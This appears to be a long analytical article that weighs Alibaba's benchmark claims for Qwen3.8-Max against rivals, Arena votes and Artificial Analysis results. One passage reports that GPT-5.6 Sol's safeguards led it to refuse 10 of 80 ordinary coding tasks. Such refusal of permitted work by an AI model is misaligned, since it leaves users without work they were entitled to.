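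Alibaba names Claude Code as the harness for three of its four in-house coding benchmarks. It mentions no exception for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI normally tests in Codex. Qwen3.8-Max beats GPT-5.6 Sol on all three, but loses to it on the fourth, QwenSVGBench, for which Alibaba names no harness. Four tests are too few to prove that the harness caused this difference, but the pattern is a reason to give Qwen3.8-Max's three wins little weight.

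Moonshot's in-house coding test is a useful comparison because Moonshot ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 64.8, well below Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, partly because its safeguards led it to refuse 10 of the 80 tasks. So the harness may not be the only reason GPT-5.6 Sol does poorly on other companies' coding tests.

Qwen3.8-Max beats Fable 5 by 0.7 points on WideSearch. Alibaba ran Qwen3.8-Max in its own harness, Qwen-Agent, and Fable 5 in Claude Code, which was built mainly for programming. A small difference in how the two harnesses handle web searches could easily produce a lead of this size. On SkillsBench, where all three American models ran in their makers' own harnesses, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max, while Opus 4.8 scored lower.

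A grader model might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. If Claude Opus 4.6 did this on PaperBench, it helped Fable 5, but Qwen3.8-Max still won by 4.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded a comparison that included no Google models. Alibaba does not name the judge for QwenReactBench or QwenSVGBench. If it was a Qwen model, it might have favoured Alibaba's model in the same way.

### The case for Alibaba's methods

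Most of these choices are normal in the industry. Moonshot also ran its own model in its own harness, Kimi Code, and compared the Terminal-Bench result with its rivals' best published scores. If a developer uses the highest score anyone has obtained with a competitor's model, it can't be accused of holding that model back.

Testing a model in a harness that suits it is also reasonable, since customers can choose that harness too. Alibaba ran Qwen3.8-Max mostly in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the scores don't depend on an Alibaba product that few people use. Alibaba Cloud made a similar point about Qwen3.7-Max, whose scores came from several harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenClaw and Qwen Code.

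The alternative is to run every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, chose this for its public dashboard, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A shared harness removes one difference between the models but still favors some of them, because an unfamiliar harness lowers some models' scores more than others'. GPT-5.5 lost at least five points on Terminal-Bench when run outside OpenAI's own harness, while Kimi K3's DeepSWE score barely changed between Kimi Code (67.5) and mini-SWE-agent (67.3).

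Repairing a benchmark is not suspicious in itself either. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving out tasks that do not run reliably is fairly common. OpenAI used 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Alibaba should have published a list of the tasks it changed and its model's score on the original version.

Alibaba also published many results that make its model look bad, including its DeepSWE and FrontierSWE scores, which it would have left out if it only wanted to claim victory.

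### Did fallbacks distort Fable 5's scores?

When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this fallback happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Benchmarks can trigger it much more often, because they contain many questions on those subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its index and 9 percent of those in Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic found fallbacks in 20.9 percent of Terminal-Bench trials.

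Anthropic also offers selected customers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. The difference between the two models' scores therefore gives a rough measure of what the safeguards cost. These are Anthropic's results, as collected by R&D World (2026):

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
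| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 |

The safeguards seem to have made a real difference to Fable 5's score only on Terminal-Bench, which includes security tasks. Without the safeguards, Fable 5 would probably have beaten Qwen3.8-Max there. The effect on Humanity's Last Exam was probably small. Fable 5 scored between seven and eight points higher than Opus 4.8, so if the same difference held on the 9 percent of questions that Opus 4.8 answered in its place, the fallbacks lowered Fable 5's score by about 0.7 points.

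Alibaba seems to have listed too high a score for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It gives 64.5, which Anthropic reports as Mythos 5's score, while Moonshot lists 63.0 for Fable 5. Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.2, well below either figure.

Fable 5's scores with fallbacks are lower, but they accurately describe the product because customers get the fallbacks too. Mythos 5 is the better comparison for judging how close Alibaba has come to Anthropic's technology, and the gap is slightly wider than with Fable 5.

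### How much could be luck?

A benchmark is a sample of all the tasks its designers could have chosen. With a different sample, every score would have come out slightly higher or lower. The *standard error* gives the typical size of this chance variation. For a test on which each task counts as solved or unsolved, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Qwen3.8-Max solved 75.1 percent of AndroidBench's 95 tasks, so:

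√(0.751 × 0.249 ÷ 95) = 0.044, or 4.4 points

In about 95 percent of samples, a model's score will be within two standard errors of its true ability. For Qwen3.8-Max, that gives a range of about 66 to 84 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.0, with a standard error of 4.5 points, so Qwen3.8-Max's 1.1-point lead is very weak evidence that it is the better model.

The gap between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both can be off. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

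error of the gap = √(first error² + second error²)

For AndroidBench this gives √(4.4² + 4.5²), or 6.3 points. The lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less than a fifth of that.

SWE-bench Pro is a much larger test, with 731 tasks in its public set according to Scale Labs. Deng and colleagues calculate margins of error for their own leaderboard in the same way. Qwen3.8-Max scored 67.7 percent, with an error of 1.7 points, and Fable 5 scored 80.0 percent, with an error of 1.5 points. The gap is 12.3 points, more than five times its error of about 2.3 points. Even if Alibaba had excluded 30 percent of the tasks as faulty, the gap would still be about four and a half times its error.

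The same calculation for other rows shows which gaps are too large to be due to chance. As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than two standard errors is weak evidence of a difference.

| Benchmark and rival | Tasks | Qwen3.8-Max's lead | Error of the gap | Lead ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | +1.1 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| AndroidBench, Fable 5 | 95 | −9.4 | 5.8 | −1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 | 89 | +2.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
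| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | 731 | +3.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 | 731 | −12.3 | 2.3 | −5.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 113 | −16.4 | 6.3 | −2.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, Fable 5 | 113 | −13.4 | 6.4 | −2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 | 2,500 | −9.7 | 1.4 | −6.9 |
| IFBench, Fable 5 | 300 | +19.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Luck therefore can't explain Fable 5's lead on SWE-bench Pro or Humanity's Last Exam, or Qwen3.8-Max's lead on IFBench. It could easily explain Qwen3.8-Max's wins over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench and over GPT-5.6 Sol on AndroidBench and SWE-bench Pro. These error estimates are probably somewhat too large, because the models worked on the same tasks, and an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and changes the gap less. A more exact calculation would need the results for each task, but Alibaba's table gives only averages.

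Alibaba repeated many tests, running each AndroidBench task three times and each Terminal-Bench task ten times. Repetition reduces only the effect of chance variation between a model's attempts at the same task, so three attempts at each of AndroidBench's 95 tasks are not equivalent to testing 285 different tasks.

Repeating AndroidBench reduces the error in Qwen3.8-Max's score only to the extent that its results vary between runs. If the model always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, every run gives the same score, and the error stays at 4.4 points however often Alibaba repeats the test. If it instead has a 75 percent chance of solving each task, averaging three runs divides the error by √3, to about 2.6 points. The true error lies somewhere between the two, and even 2.6 points is more than twice the model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

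Running a benchmark more times also doesn't correct for a faulty task, a biased judge or an unsuitable harness. For example, a test that rejects correct code will reject it on every run.

### Kimi K3's published scores

Moonshot published scores for Kimi K3 on eleven of the measures in Alibaba's first table, and K3 is ahead of Qwen3.8-Max on nine of them. These results are evidence against Alibaba's claim, reported by Nusca, that its model beats K3 on key benchmarks.

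Each company ran its own model, so their scores are comparable only if they used the same tests. Both companies also list results for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. Where those results agree, the companies very likely used the same version of the test.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 | Do the other models' scores agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 56.6 | 67.5 | yes |
| MLS-Bench-Lite | 41.0 | 48.3 | yes |
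| Toolathlon Verified | 72.5 | 76.5 | yes |
| Automation-Bench | 27.3 | 30.8 | yes |
| JobBench | 53.4 | 54.3 | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 88.3 | not Fable 5's |
| Agents' Last Exam, pass rate | 27.0 | 28.3 | not GPT-5.6 Sol's |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 93.5 | not Opus 4.8's |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.6 | 43.5 | only Fable 5's |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 56.2 | 56.0 | not Fable 5's |
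| FrontierSWE | 73.5 | 81.2 | no |

K3 leads on all five tests where the other models' scores agree. Its largest lead is 10.9 points, on DeepSWE. The harness is unlikely to explain this lead, because K3 scored almost the same in mini-SWE-agent, one of the two harnesses Alibaba tried. But DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so the lead is about 1.7 standard errors and could be partly due to luck. The 0.9-point lead on JobBench is negligible.

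Some of the scores that Alibaba and Moonshot report for other models probably match because both companies took them from the same leaderboards, so the match doesn't show that they tested their own models in the same way. On MLS-Bench-Lite, for example, Moonshot ran K3 in Kimi Code, while Alibaba used Claude Code with a five-hour limit. The comparison is good enough to show that K3 was probably stronger than Qwen3.8-Max at agentic work, but not by how much.

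Some of the other rows are less useful. The differences on Humanity's Last Exam are only 0.1 and 0.2 points, while the two tables' scores for Opus 4.8 without tools differ by 4.1 points. The FrontierSWE figures are dominance scores from different sets of results, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that Qwen3.8-Max may trail K3. K3 was 5.4 points behind Fable 5 in Moonshot's table, and Qwen3.8-Max was 15.3 points behind it in Alibaba's.

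Alibaba has a better case on visual tests. Qwen3.8-Max scores higher than K3 on eight that appear in both companies' tables, including MMMU-Pro, CharXiv and Video-MME. Six of those leads are a point or less, but it is 3.6 points ahead at reading scientific charts in CharXiv and 5.6 ahead on BabyVision, when both models can run code. It also leads on the older computer-use test, OSWorld-Verified, by 86.1 to 84.8, but K3 leads on OSWorld 2.0 by 58.3 to 46.7, counting partial credit.

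### Gemini 3.1 Pro's published scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the model's results from February, and OpenAI included it in its own tables in July. Together they cover six of the rows in Alibaba's first table:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Publisher of Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 94.3 | Google DeepMind |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.6 | 44.4 | Google DeepMind |
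| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 56.2 | 51.4 | Google DeepMind |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.7 | 54.2 | Google DeepMind |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 70.7 | OpenAI |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 56.6 | 11.8 | OpenAI |

Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro are level on academic knowledge. Gemini leads by about three questions on GPQA Diamond and by less than the likely error on Humanity's Last Exam. When the models can use tools on Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3.8-Max leads by 4.8 points, but Google blocked Gemini from searching certain websites and Alibaba does not say whether it did the same for Qwen. If Qwen3.8-Max could reach pages with the exam's answers, that alone might explain its lead.

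The programming results against Gemini 3.1 Pro are much less ambiguous. Alibaba's corrections to SWE-bench Pro may have raised Qwen3.8-Max's score, but they would have to add 99 solved tasks to explain its 13.5-point lead. On DeepSWE, its lead is 44.8 points, or about 51 of the 113 tasks. OpenAI competes with Google and had no reason to find the best settings for Gemini, but a different harness is very unlikely to close so large a gap. Even Qwen3.7-Max scored 21.6, higher than Gemini.

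Google's other figures cannot be compared fairly with Alibaba's. Its Terminal-Bench score of 68.5 is from version 2.0, before 28 tasks were repaired. On MRCR v2, Google reports 84.9 for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, while Alibaba's 92.9 is for texts up to twice as long. Tests with similar names can also differ greatly in content. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 58.0 on Toolathlon in OpenAI's table and 74.9 on Toolathlon Verified in Alibaba's.

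## How did people rank it in Arena's blind votes?

On Arena, the site Alibaba cited in its launch press release, people choose which of two anonymous answers they prefer, whereas Alibaba's tables compare models on fixed tasks. Qwen3.8-Max did well in its first days there, ranking second for questions about images, fourth for building web pages and fifth for general chat. It trailed Fable 5 only slightly on chat and images, and probably ranked above it for web pages. On Arena's separate ranking of agents, which doesn't use these votes, it came 11th, well behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

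### How votes become ratings

Arena began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the founding post by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, reported 4,700 valid votes after about a week. By 22 November 2026, the Text board alone had 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

A user types a request, and two unnamed models answer it. The user votes for the better answer and then sees the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Users can also choose two models and compare them openly, but those votes don't count.

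Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. A 60 percent win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 70 points, so A should be about 140 points above C and beat it 69 percent of the time. If A beats C in only 62 of 100 votes, no set of ratings fits all three results exactly. The method picks the ratings that make the whole set of votes most likely.

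The gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins, by the same formula that applies to Alibaba's in-house React and SVG tests. Fable 5 was 13 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max on the Text board at launch, so its expected share was:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−13 ÷ 400)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.928) = 0.519

Fable 5 should therefore win about 52 of 100 comparisons between the two. A gap of 100 points would give it 64.

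Each rating has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes come in. On the web-development board in February, a model with about 1,600 votes had a margin of ±17 points and one with about 10,000 votes had ±8, according to Arena (2026). Arena uses these margins to work out a *rank spread*, the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lowest plausible rating is above this model's highest

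worst rank = 1 + number of models whose highest plausible rating is above this model's lowest

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. On the Text board, Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,496 and Fable 5 scored 1,509, and Arena listed them four places apart. If each score had a margin of ±8, Qwen3.8-Max could be as high as 1,504 and Fable 5 as low as 1,501, so Arena would treat them as tied.

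### The first rankings

These are Qwen3.8-Max's places on Arena's voting boards in August:

| Board | Date | Rank | Rating | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | launch | 5th | 1,496 | Fable 5 1st (1,509), Kimi K3 13th |
| Text | 10 August | 6th | 1,497 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 4th |
| Text | the following week | 8th | no figure | Fable 5 1st, Kimi K3 12th |
| Vision | launch | 2nd | 1,301 | Fable 5 1st (1,315) |
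| Front-end code (WebDev) | launch | 4th | 1,667 | Claude Opus 5 1st (1,686), Kimi K3 ahead of Qwen (1,675) |
| Image-to-WebDev | August | 2nd | 1,631 | Claude Opus 5 1st (1,670) |

Alibaba's press release gives the launch ranks for Text, Vision and front-end code, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the ratings for Vision and front-end code. The launch rating for Text comes from 0dev's *Qwen 3.8-Max Enters Top 5 in LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard*, an article on a small news site. This is a weaker source, but the rank it gives matches Alibaba's.

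**Text** covers everyday chat. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Other Chinese AI Models Shine in Arena Rankings* (2026) shows that Qwen3.8-Max slipped from fifth to sixth in a week, even though its rating rose by a point. Newly listed models probably pushed it down. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered in second place the week Qwen3.8-Max fell to eighth, according to 0dev's *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* (2026).

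Qwen3.8-Max ranked well above Kimi K3 on the chat leaderboard, but places there can be only a few points apart. In November, 34 points separated first place from 15th, so the top model should beat the 15th in about 55 of 100 comparisons.

By 22 November, Qwen3.8-Max was no longer in the top 15, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Kimi K3 was in it either. Fable 5 was sixth with a rating of 1,504, while the 15th model had 1,493.

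The **Vision** board covers questions about images. Fable 5 led Qwen3.8-Max by 14 points, so it should win about 52 of 100 comparisons between them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had joined this board the week before, so both ranked below Qwen3.8-Max. No Google model ranked above it either. This fits Alibaba's own results, in which Qwen3.8-Max did best at understanding images.

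Arena's Code Arena: WebDev board ranks models on **front-end code**, the part of a website or app that people see and use. Kimi K3 was eight points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max, enough to win about 51 of 100 comparisons. 0dev's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max Reaches #4 on Frontend Code Arena Leaderboard* puts Qwen3.8-Max in fourth place, roughly level with Claude Opus 5 at its "high" setting, which was probably third. If so, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were already on the board, ranked below Qwen3.8-Max.

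Fable 5 was first on this board on 19 June, with a rating of 1,654 (Arena, 2026). Arena recalculated Fable 5's rating in July using only votes from 1 July onwards, so the June figure isn't directly comparable with Qwen3.8-Max's 1,667. The improvement over Qwen3.7-Max is much clearer, as the older model's rating in June was 1,530, which is 137 points lower. If the scale did not shift much over the summer, the new model should beat the old one in about 69 of 100 comparisons.

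In Arena's general coding ranking, Kimi K3 was eighth and Qwen3.8-Max 10th at launch. On 10 August, they were sixth and eighth. Kimi K3 was therefore ahead in both coding rankings, though behind in chat.

In **Image-to-WebDev**, models build a web page from a picture. 0dev's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max Secures Second Place in Image-to-WebDev Arena* reported that Qwen3.8-Max was 39 points behind Claude Opus 5. With that gap, Opus 5 should win about 56 of 100 comparisons between the two. Fable 5 had been on the leaderboard since 17 July and ranked lower than both.

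### Agent Arena

Agent Arena ranks models on tasks that users give to an AI agent, with no second answer to compare. Arena judges each session by signs such as whether the agent finished the task, whether its tools worked and whether it followed the user's corrections. From these it estimates a "net improvement", the effect of choosing a particular model on the outcome, as Arena explained when it launched the board in June.

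Arena (2026) gives these results from a ranking dated 13 August:

| Model | Rank | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1st | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 2nd | +12.01% | $2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xHigh) | 4th | +10.86% | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | 6th | +9.78% | $1.11 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 11th | +7.61% | $0.38 |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | 14th | +6.74% | $0.21 |

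Gemini 3.1 Pro had only +1.4 percent in the June version.

This is Qwen3.8-Max's weakest result on Arena, and it matters more than the chat ranking for anyone who wants an agent. Fable 5's lead is consistent with Alibaba's own tables, where Fable 5 wins most of the agentic tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is larger than those tables would suggest. Opus 4.8 also did better with Arena's users, although Qwen3.8-Max beats it on 20 of the 31 rows in Alibaba's first table.

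However, a typical task with Qwen3.8-Max cost about a sixth as much as with Fable 5 and a little over a quarter as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. No model that Arena listed above it cost less per task.

The scoring had flaws at the time. One signal measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model could earn this credit only after making a mistake, so making more mistakes gave it more chances. Arena changed this on 30 September, writing that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage. In October, it fixed a similar problem with command-line errors. The August percentages are therefore a rough guide and aren't comparable with later ones.

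Arena introduced a new index on 18 November, according to its methodology page. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models. Qwen3.8-Max, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all outside the top 15, which newer models filled. Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's successor to Qwen3.8-Max, was 21st.

### The September snapshot

Alibaba released an updated version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, on 2 September. It used the same base model with further training for coding and office-style tasks, according to Kocpc, a technology news site. TechNode reported that Alibaba said the update raised the model's front-end rating by 22 points to 1,691 and put it in first place.

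Enterprise DNA's *Qwen3.8-Max-0902 tops Code Arena WebDev* reports that the new version leads Claude Opus 5 by a slim three points. Under the rating formula, a lead that size means the new version should win about 504 of 1,000 comparisons with Opus 5.

The three-point lead is well within the likely margin of error, so the two models were effectively tied. Even if each model already had around 10,000 votes and a margin of ±8, the margin on the gap between them would be √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points. A three-point lead would exceed the margin on the gap only if each model's own margin were about ±2, which would take roughly 140,000 votes per model. In June, the whole board had 391,241 votes for 90 models.

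The 22-point gain over the original Qwen3.8-Max is more likely to be real, but it is also modest, and the new version should win about 53 of 100 comparisons with the old one. If the new version's score had a margin of error of ±17 points, typical of a model with few votes, and the old one's had ±8, the margin on the gain would be about ±19 points, just under the gain itself.

The new version did not hold first place for long. Another 0dev article reports that it entered the front-end ranking in fourth place, not first. Both accounts could be true if they describe different days. Arena added Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to the board on 2 September and GPT-6 Astra on 5 September. By the end of October, it had added more than a dozen other new models.

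### What the votes measure

Arena's voters choose their own requests and decide what makes a good answer. The ratings therefore reflect whether an answer is clear, useful and pleasant to read, which a benchmark with a fixed answer key largely doesn't measure. But voters who don't know the right answer can vote for a wrong one that sounds confident.

The Text board's November ratings show that this kind of voting reveals little about difficult work. Fable 5 was rated 1,504, slightly above its successors Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which both had 1,502. The much older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503. On the Coding Index, however, Fable 5.2 was first by 107 points, while neither Fable 5 nor Opus 4.6 was in the top 15. All four models handle everyday chat about equally well, so people can hardly tell them apart there. Qwen3.8-Max's 13-point deficit on the Text board is therefore weak evidence that it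 was close to Fable 5 at anything harder.

Votes on web pages are more informative because a voter can click the buttons and see whether they work. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the skill being tested as creating an appealing application that works as the user intended. In the version Epoch AI describes, every model is told to act as an expert programmer and "great UI/UX designer" and is promised a $1 million tip for good work.

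A voter looking at the finished page is much less likely to notice that it stores passwords unsafely or that its code will be hard to change later. This may explain why Qwen3.8-Max ranked so high for web pages but scored more than 13 points below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, which uses hidden tests to check changes to existing software. The votes are more useful for choosing a model to design a landing page, while DeepSWE is more useful for choosing one to work on a large codebase.

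Voters also respond to things that have little to do with quality. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. People in these chats tended to favour the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings on its text, vision, search and document boards. It uses a similar correction, called style control, to limit how much a model gains from presentation, such as longer answers or heavier formatting.

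### Criticisms and Arena's replies

The best-known criticism of Arena is that developers can test several unreleased versions of a model there under codenames and then release only the one that did best. Willison wrote about this in spring 2025, after the paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many versions can raise a rating by luck alone. If a developer tries ten equally good versions, each with a margin of ±17, the highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 13 points too high. That is as large as Fable 5's lead over Qwen3.8-Max on the Text board.

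A developer can also tune a version of its model to please voters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that the Llama model Meta released had no such tuning, "so it's further down" the leaderboard.

Arena defends the practice in its FAQ, arguing that AI companies have always tested many variations privately and that Arena lets the public take part and influence which ones move forward. A tested model joins the leaderboard under its official name if it meets both the company's criteria for release and Arena's rules. This defense answers the complaint about secrecy better than the one about selection, since the company still decides which version to release.

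Alibaba almost certainly tested Qwen3.8-Max on Arena before launch. Arena added the model to three boards on 2 August, just as Alibaba was opening it to developers, so people must already have voted on it. Testing before launch is normal for a new model, and nothing shows that Alibaba tried an unusual number of versions.

Qwen3.8-Max's ratings also stayed stable as new votes came in, whereas a lucky pick's would tend to drop early. Its Text rating went from 1,496 to 1,497 in the first week. Its front-end rating was 1,668 at its debut and about 1,669 when the September version came out. Claude Opus 5, by comparison, fell from 1,705 to 1,686 on the front-end board in its first weeks. A stable rating can't rule out tuning for voters' tastes, though, because the benefit of tuning would last.

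People voted on the hosted model. The open checkpoint accepts only text, so the Vision and Image-to-WebDev results don't apply to it.

Another criticism is that some models appear in more comparisons than others. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a university team's comparison of several ranking methods. The team found that Bradley-Terry could be accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. The team got the most consistent results from Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports.

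Arena's published ranking code now includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly. Uneven comparison counts are still a good reason to be cautious about ranks from a model's first few days, including those in Alibaba's press release.

Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks, and it shares some conversations with them after removing details that could identify users. A company could use these conversations to learn what voters like and train its models to match. Arena says sharing data helps researchers check its results and developers improve their models. There is no evidence that Alibaba received better treatment than its rivals, several of which also test models on the site.

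## What did Artificial Analysis find when it ran its own tests?

Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the Intelligence Index, runs every model itself under the same settings, which avoids most of the doubts about harnesses and copied scores in Alibaba's tables. In early August, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 on the index, one point below Kimi K3, three below GPT-5.6 Sol and four below Fable 5. It was well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 46 in June. Qwen3.8-Max fell further behind when Artificial Analysis made the index harder in the autumn.

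### The index in August

Qwen3.8-Max launched under version 4.1 of the index, a weighted average of nine tests. The weights come from Artificial Analysis' June announcement, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | produce files for professional tasks | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | complete tasks in a command line | 16% |
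| τ³-Banking | serve simulated bank customers | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answer hard academic questions, text only | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | answer factual questions or admit not knowing | 12% |
| SciCode | write Python code for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | answer multiple-choice science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | answer questions about 100,000 tokens of documents | 6% |
| CritPt | solve unpublished physics problems at research level | 6% |

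The first three tests are agentic and make up half the index. A ten-point gain on τ³-Banking adds 1.4 points to a model's total, while the same gain on GPQA Diamond adds 0.6.

Artificial Analysis runs every model on Terminal-Bench in the Terminus 2 harness, normally with a limit of two hours per task. That is less than half the time Alibaba allowed its own model.

These are the scores and average costs per task around the time of the launch. The figures for Qwen3.8-Max come from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, and those for the two leaders come from Artificial Analysis' July ranking.

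| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | July |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.86 | August |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | $1.14 | August |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 | July |
| GLM 5.2 | 51 | $0.57 | August |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46 | $0.53 | August |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | no figure | June |

Qwen3.8-Max scored ten points higher than Qwen3.7-Max, which confirms that Alibaba's new model is much better than its old one. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both ranked above Qwen3.8-Max, which contradicts Alibaba's claim in July that the model was second only to Fable 5.

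Qwen3.8-Max's one-point deficit against Kimi K3 could easily be chance. τ³-Banking has 97 tasks, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, which adds 0.7 points of uncertainty to the index. Terminal-Bench adds about 0.6 points for a model that solves 85 percent of its 89 tasks. These two tests alone give each model's index score a standard error of about 0.9 points. The four-point deficit against Fable 5 is harder to attribute to chance.

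Fable 5's score includes answers from its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered without this help. The fallbacks are therefore unlikely to have inflated its lead.

### Why the score rose from 56 to 58

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Qwen3.8-Max had 58 points later in August. The model had not improved, but on 6 August Artificial Analysis (2026) had released version 4.1.1 of the index, which marks four of the nine tests differently.

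Artificial Analysis replaced the three older models that graded Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience with a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna. It also adopted a corrected version of τ³-Banking. The old version's grader had made errors when an agent ran into a problem and then recovered.

Other models' scores rose too. Kimi K3 went from 57 to 60, Opus 4.8 from 56 to 57, and Qwen3.7-Max from 46 to 47. This makes it less likely that a fault in the service Alibaba provided for the tests explains the change in Qwen3.8-Max's score.

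Kimi K3's three-point rise is partly due to rounding, since Artificial Analysis put the largest increase for any model at 2.7 points. A move from 57.4 to 59.6, for example, is 2.2 points but appears as three when both scores are rounded. Kimi K3's rounded lead over Qwen3.8-Max grew from one point to two, but the actual change may be smaller or larger than one point.

Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 under the new grading, ranking fifth overall and second among open-weight models. Claude Opus 5 led with 63. Fable 5's 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 aren't comparable with Qwen3.8-Max's score because they date from before the grading changed.

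### First place in the banking test

Qwen3.8-Max's best result was on τ³-Banking, where it completed 51.3 percent of the tasks, more than any other model that Artificial Analysis had tested.

In the test, from the software company Sierra, the model acts as a bank's customer service agent and another AI model plays the customer. The agent has to find the rules that apply by searching about 700 policy documents, which total around 195,000 tokens and cover 21 kinds of product.

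For example, a customer might report a card payment they did not make. The agent has to find the policy on disputes, check whether the customer qualifies, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit if the policy requires one. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't read them may not know it can take a necessary step. At the end, a program checks the bank's database, and an agent that never opened the dispute scores nothing, even if its explanation was polite and accurate.

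The result is good evidence that Qwen3.8-Max can follow complicated written procedures, a skill many businesses would pay for. The first-place ranking is uncertain, because a lead of a few points would be smaller than the test's standard error of about 5. Even the best model failed nearly half the tasks.

### Close to Fable 5 on professional work

Qwen3.8-Max did almost as well as Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, the test with the largest weight in the index. Artificial Analysis takes the test's 220 tasks from GDPval, a public OpenAI dataset that covers 44 occupations.

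The model gets a task and any reference files on an isolated computer. It can search the web, read pages, run commands and, if it accepts images as input, view them. It has up to 250 turns, each made up of one message and its tool calls. It then submits its files, such as a report or a spreadsheet, or gives up.

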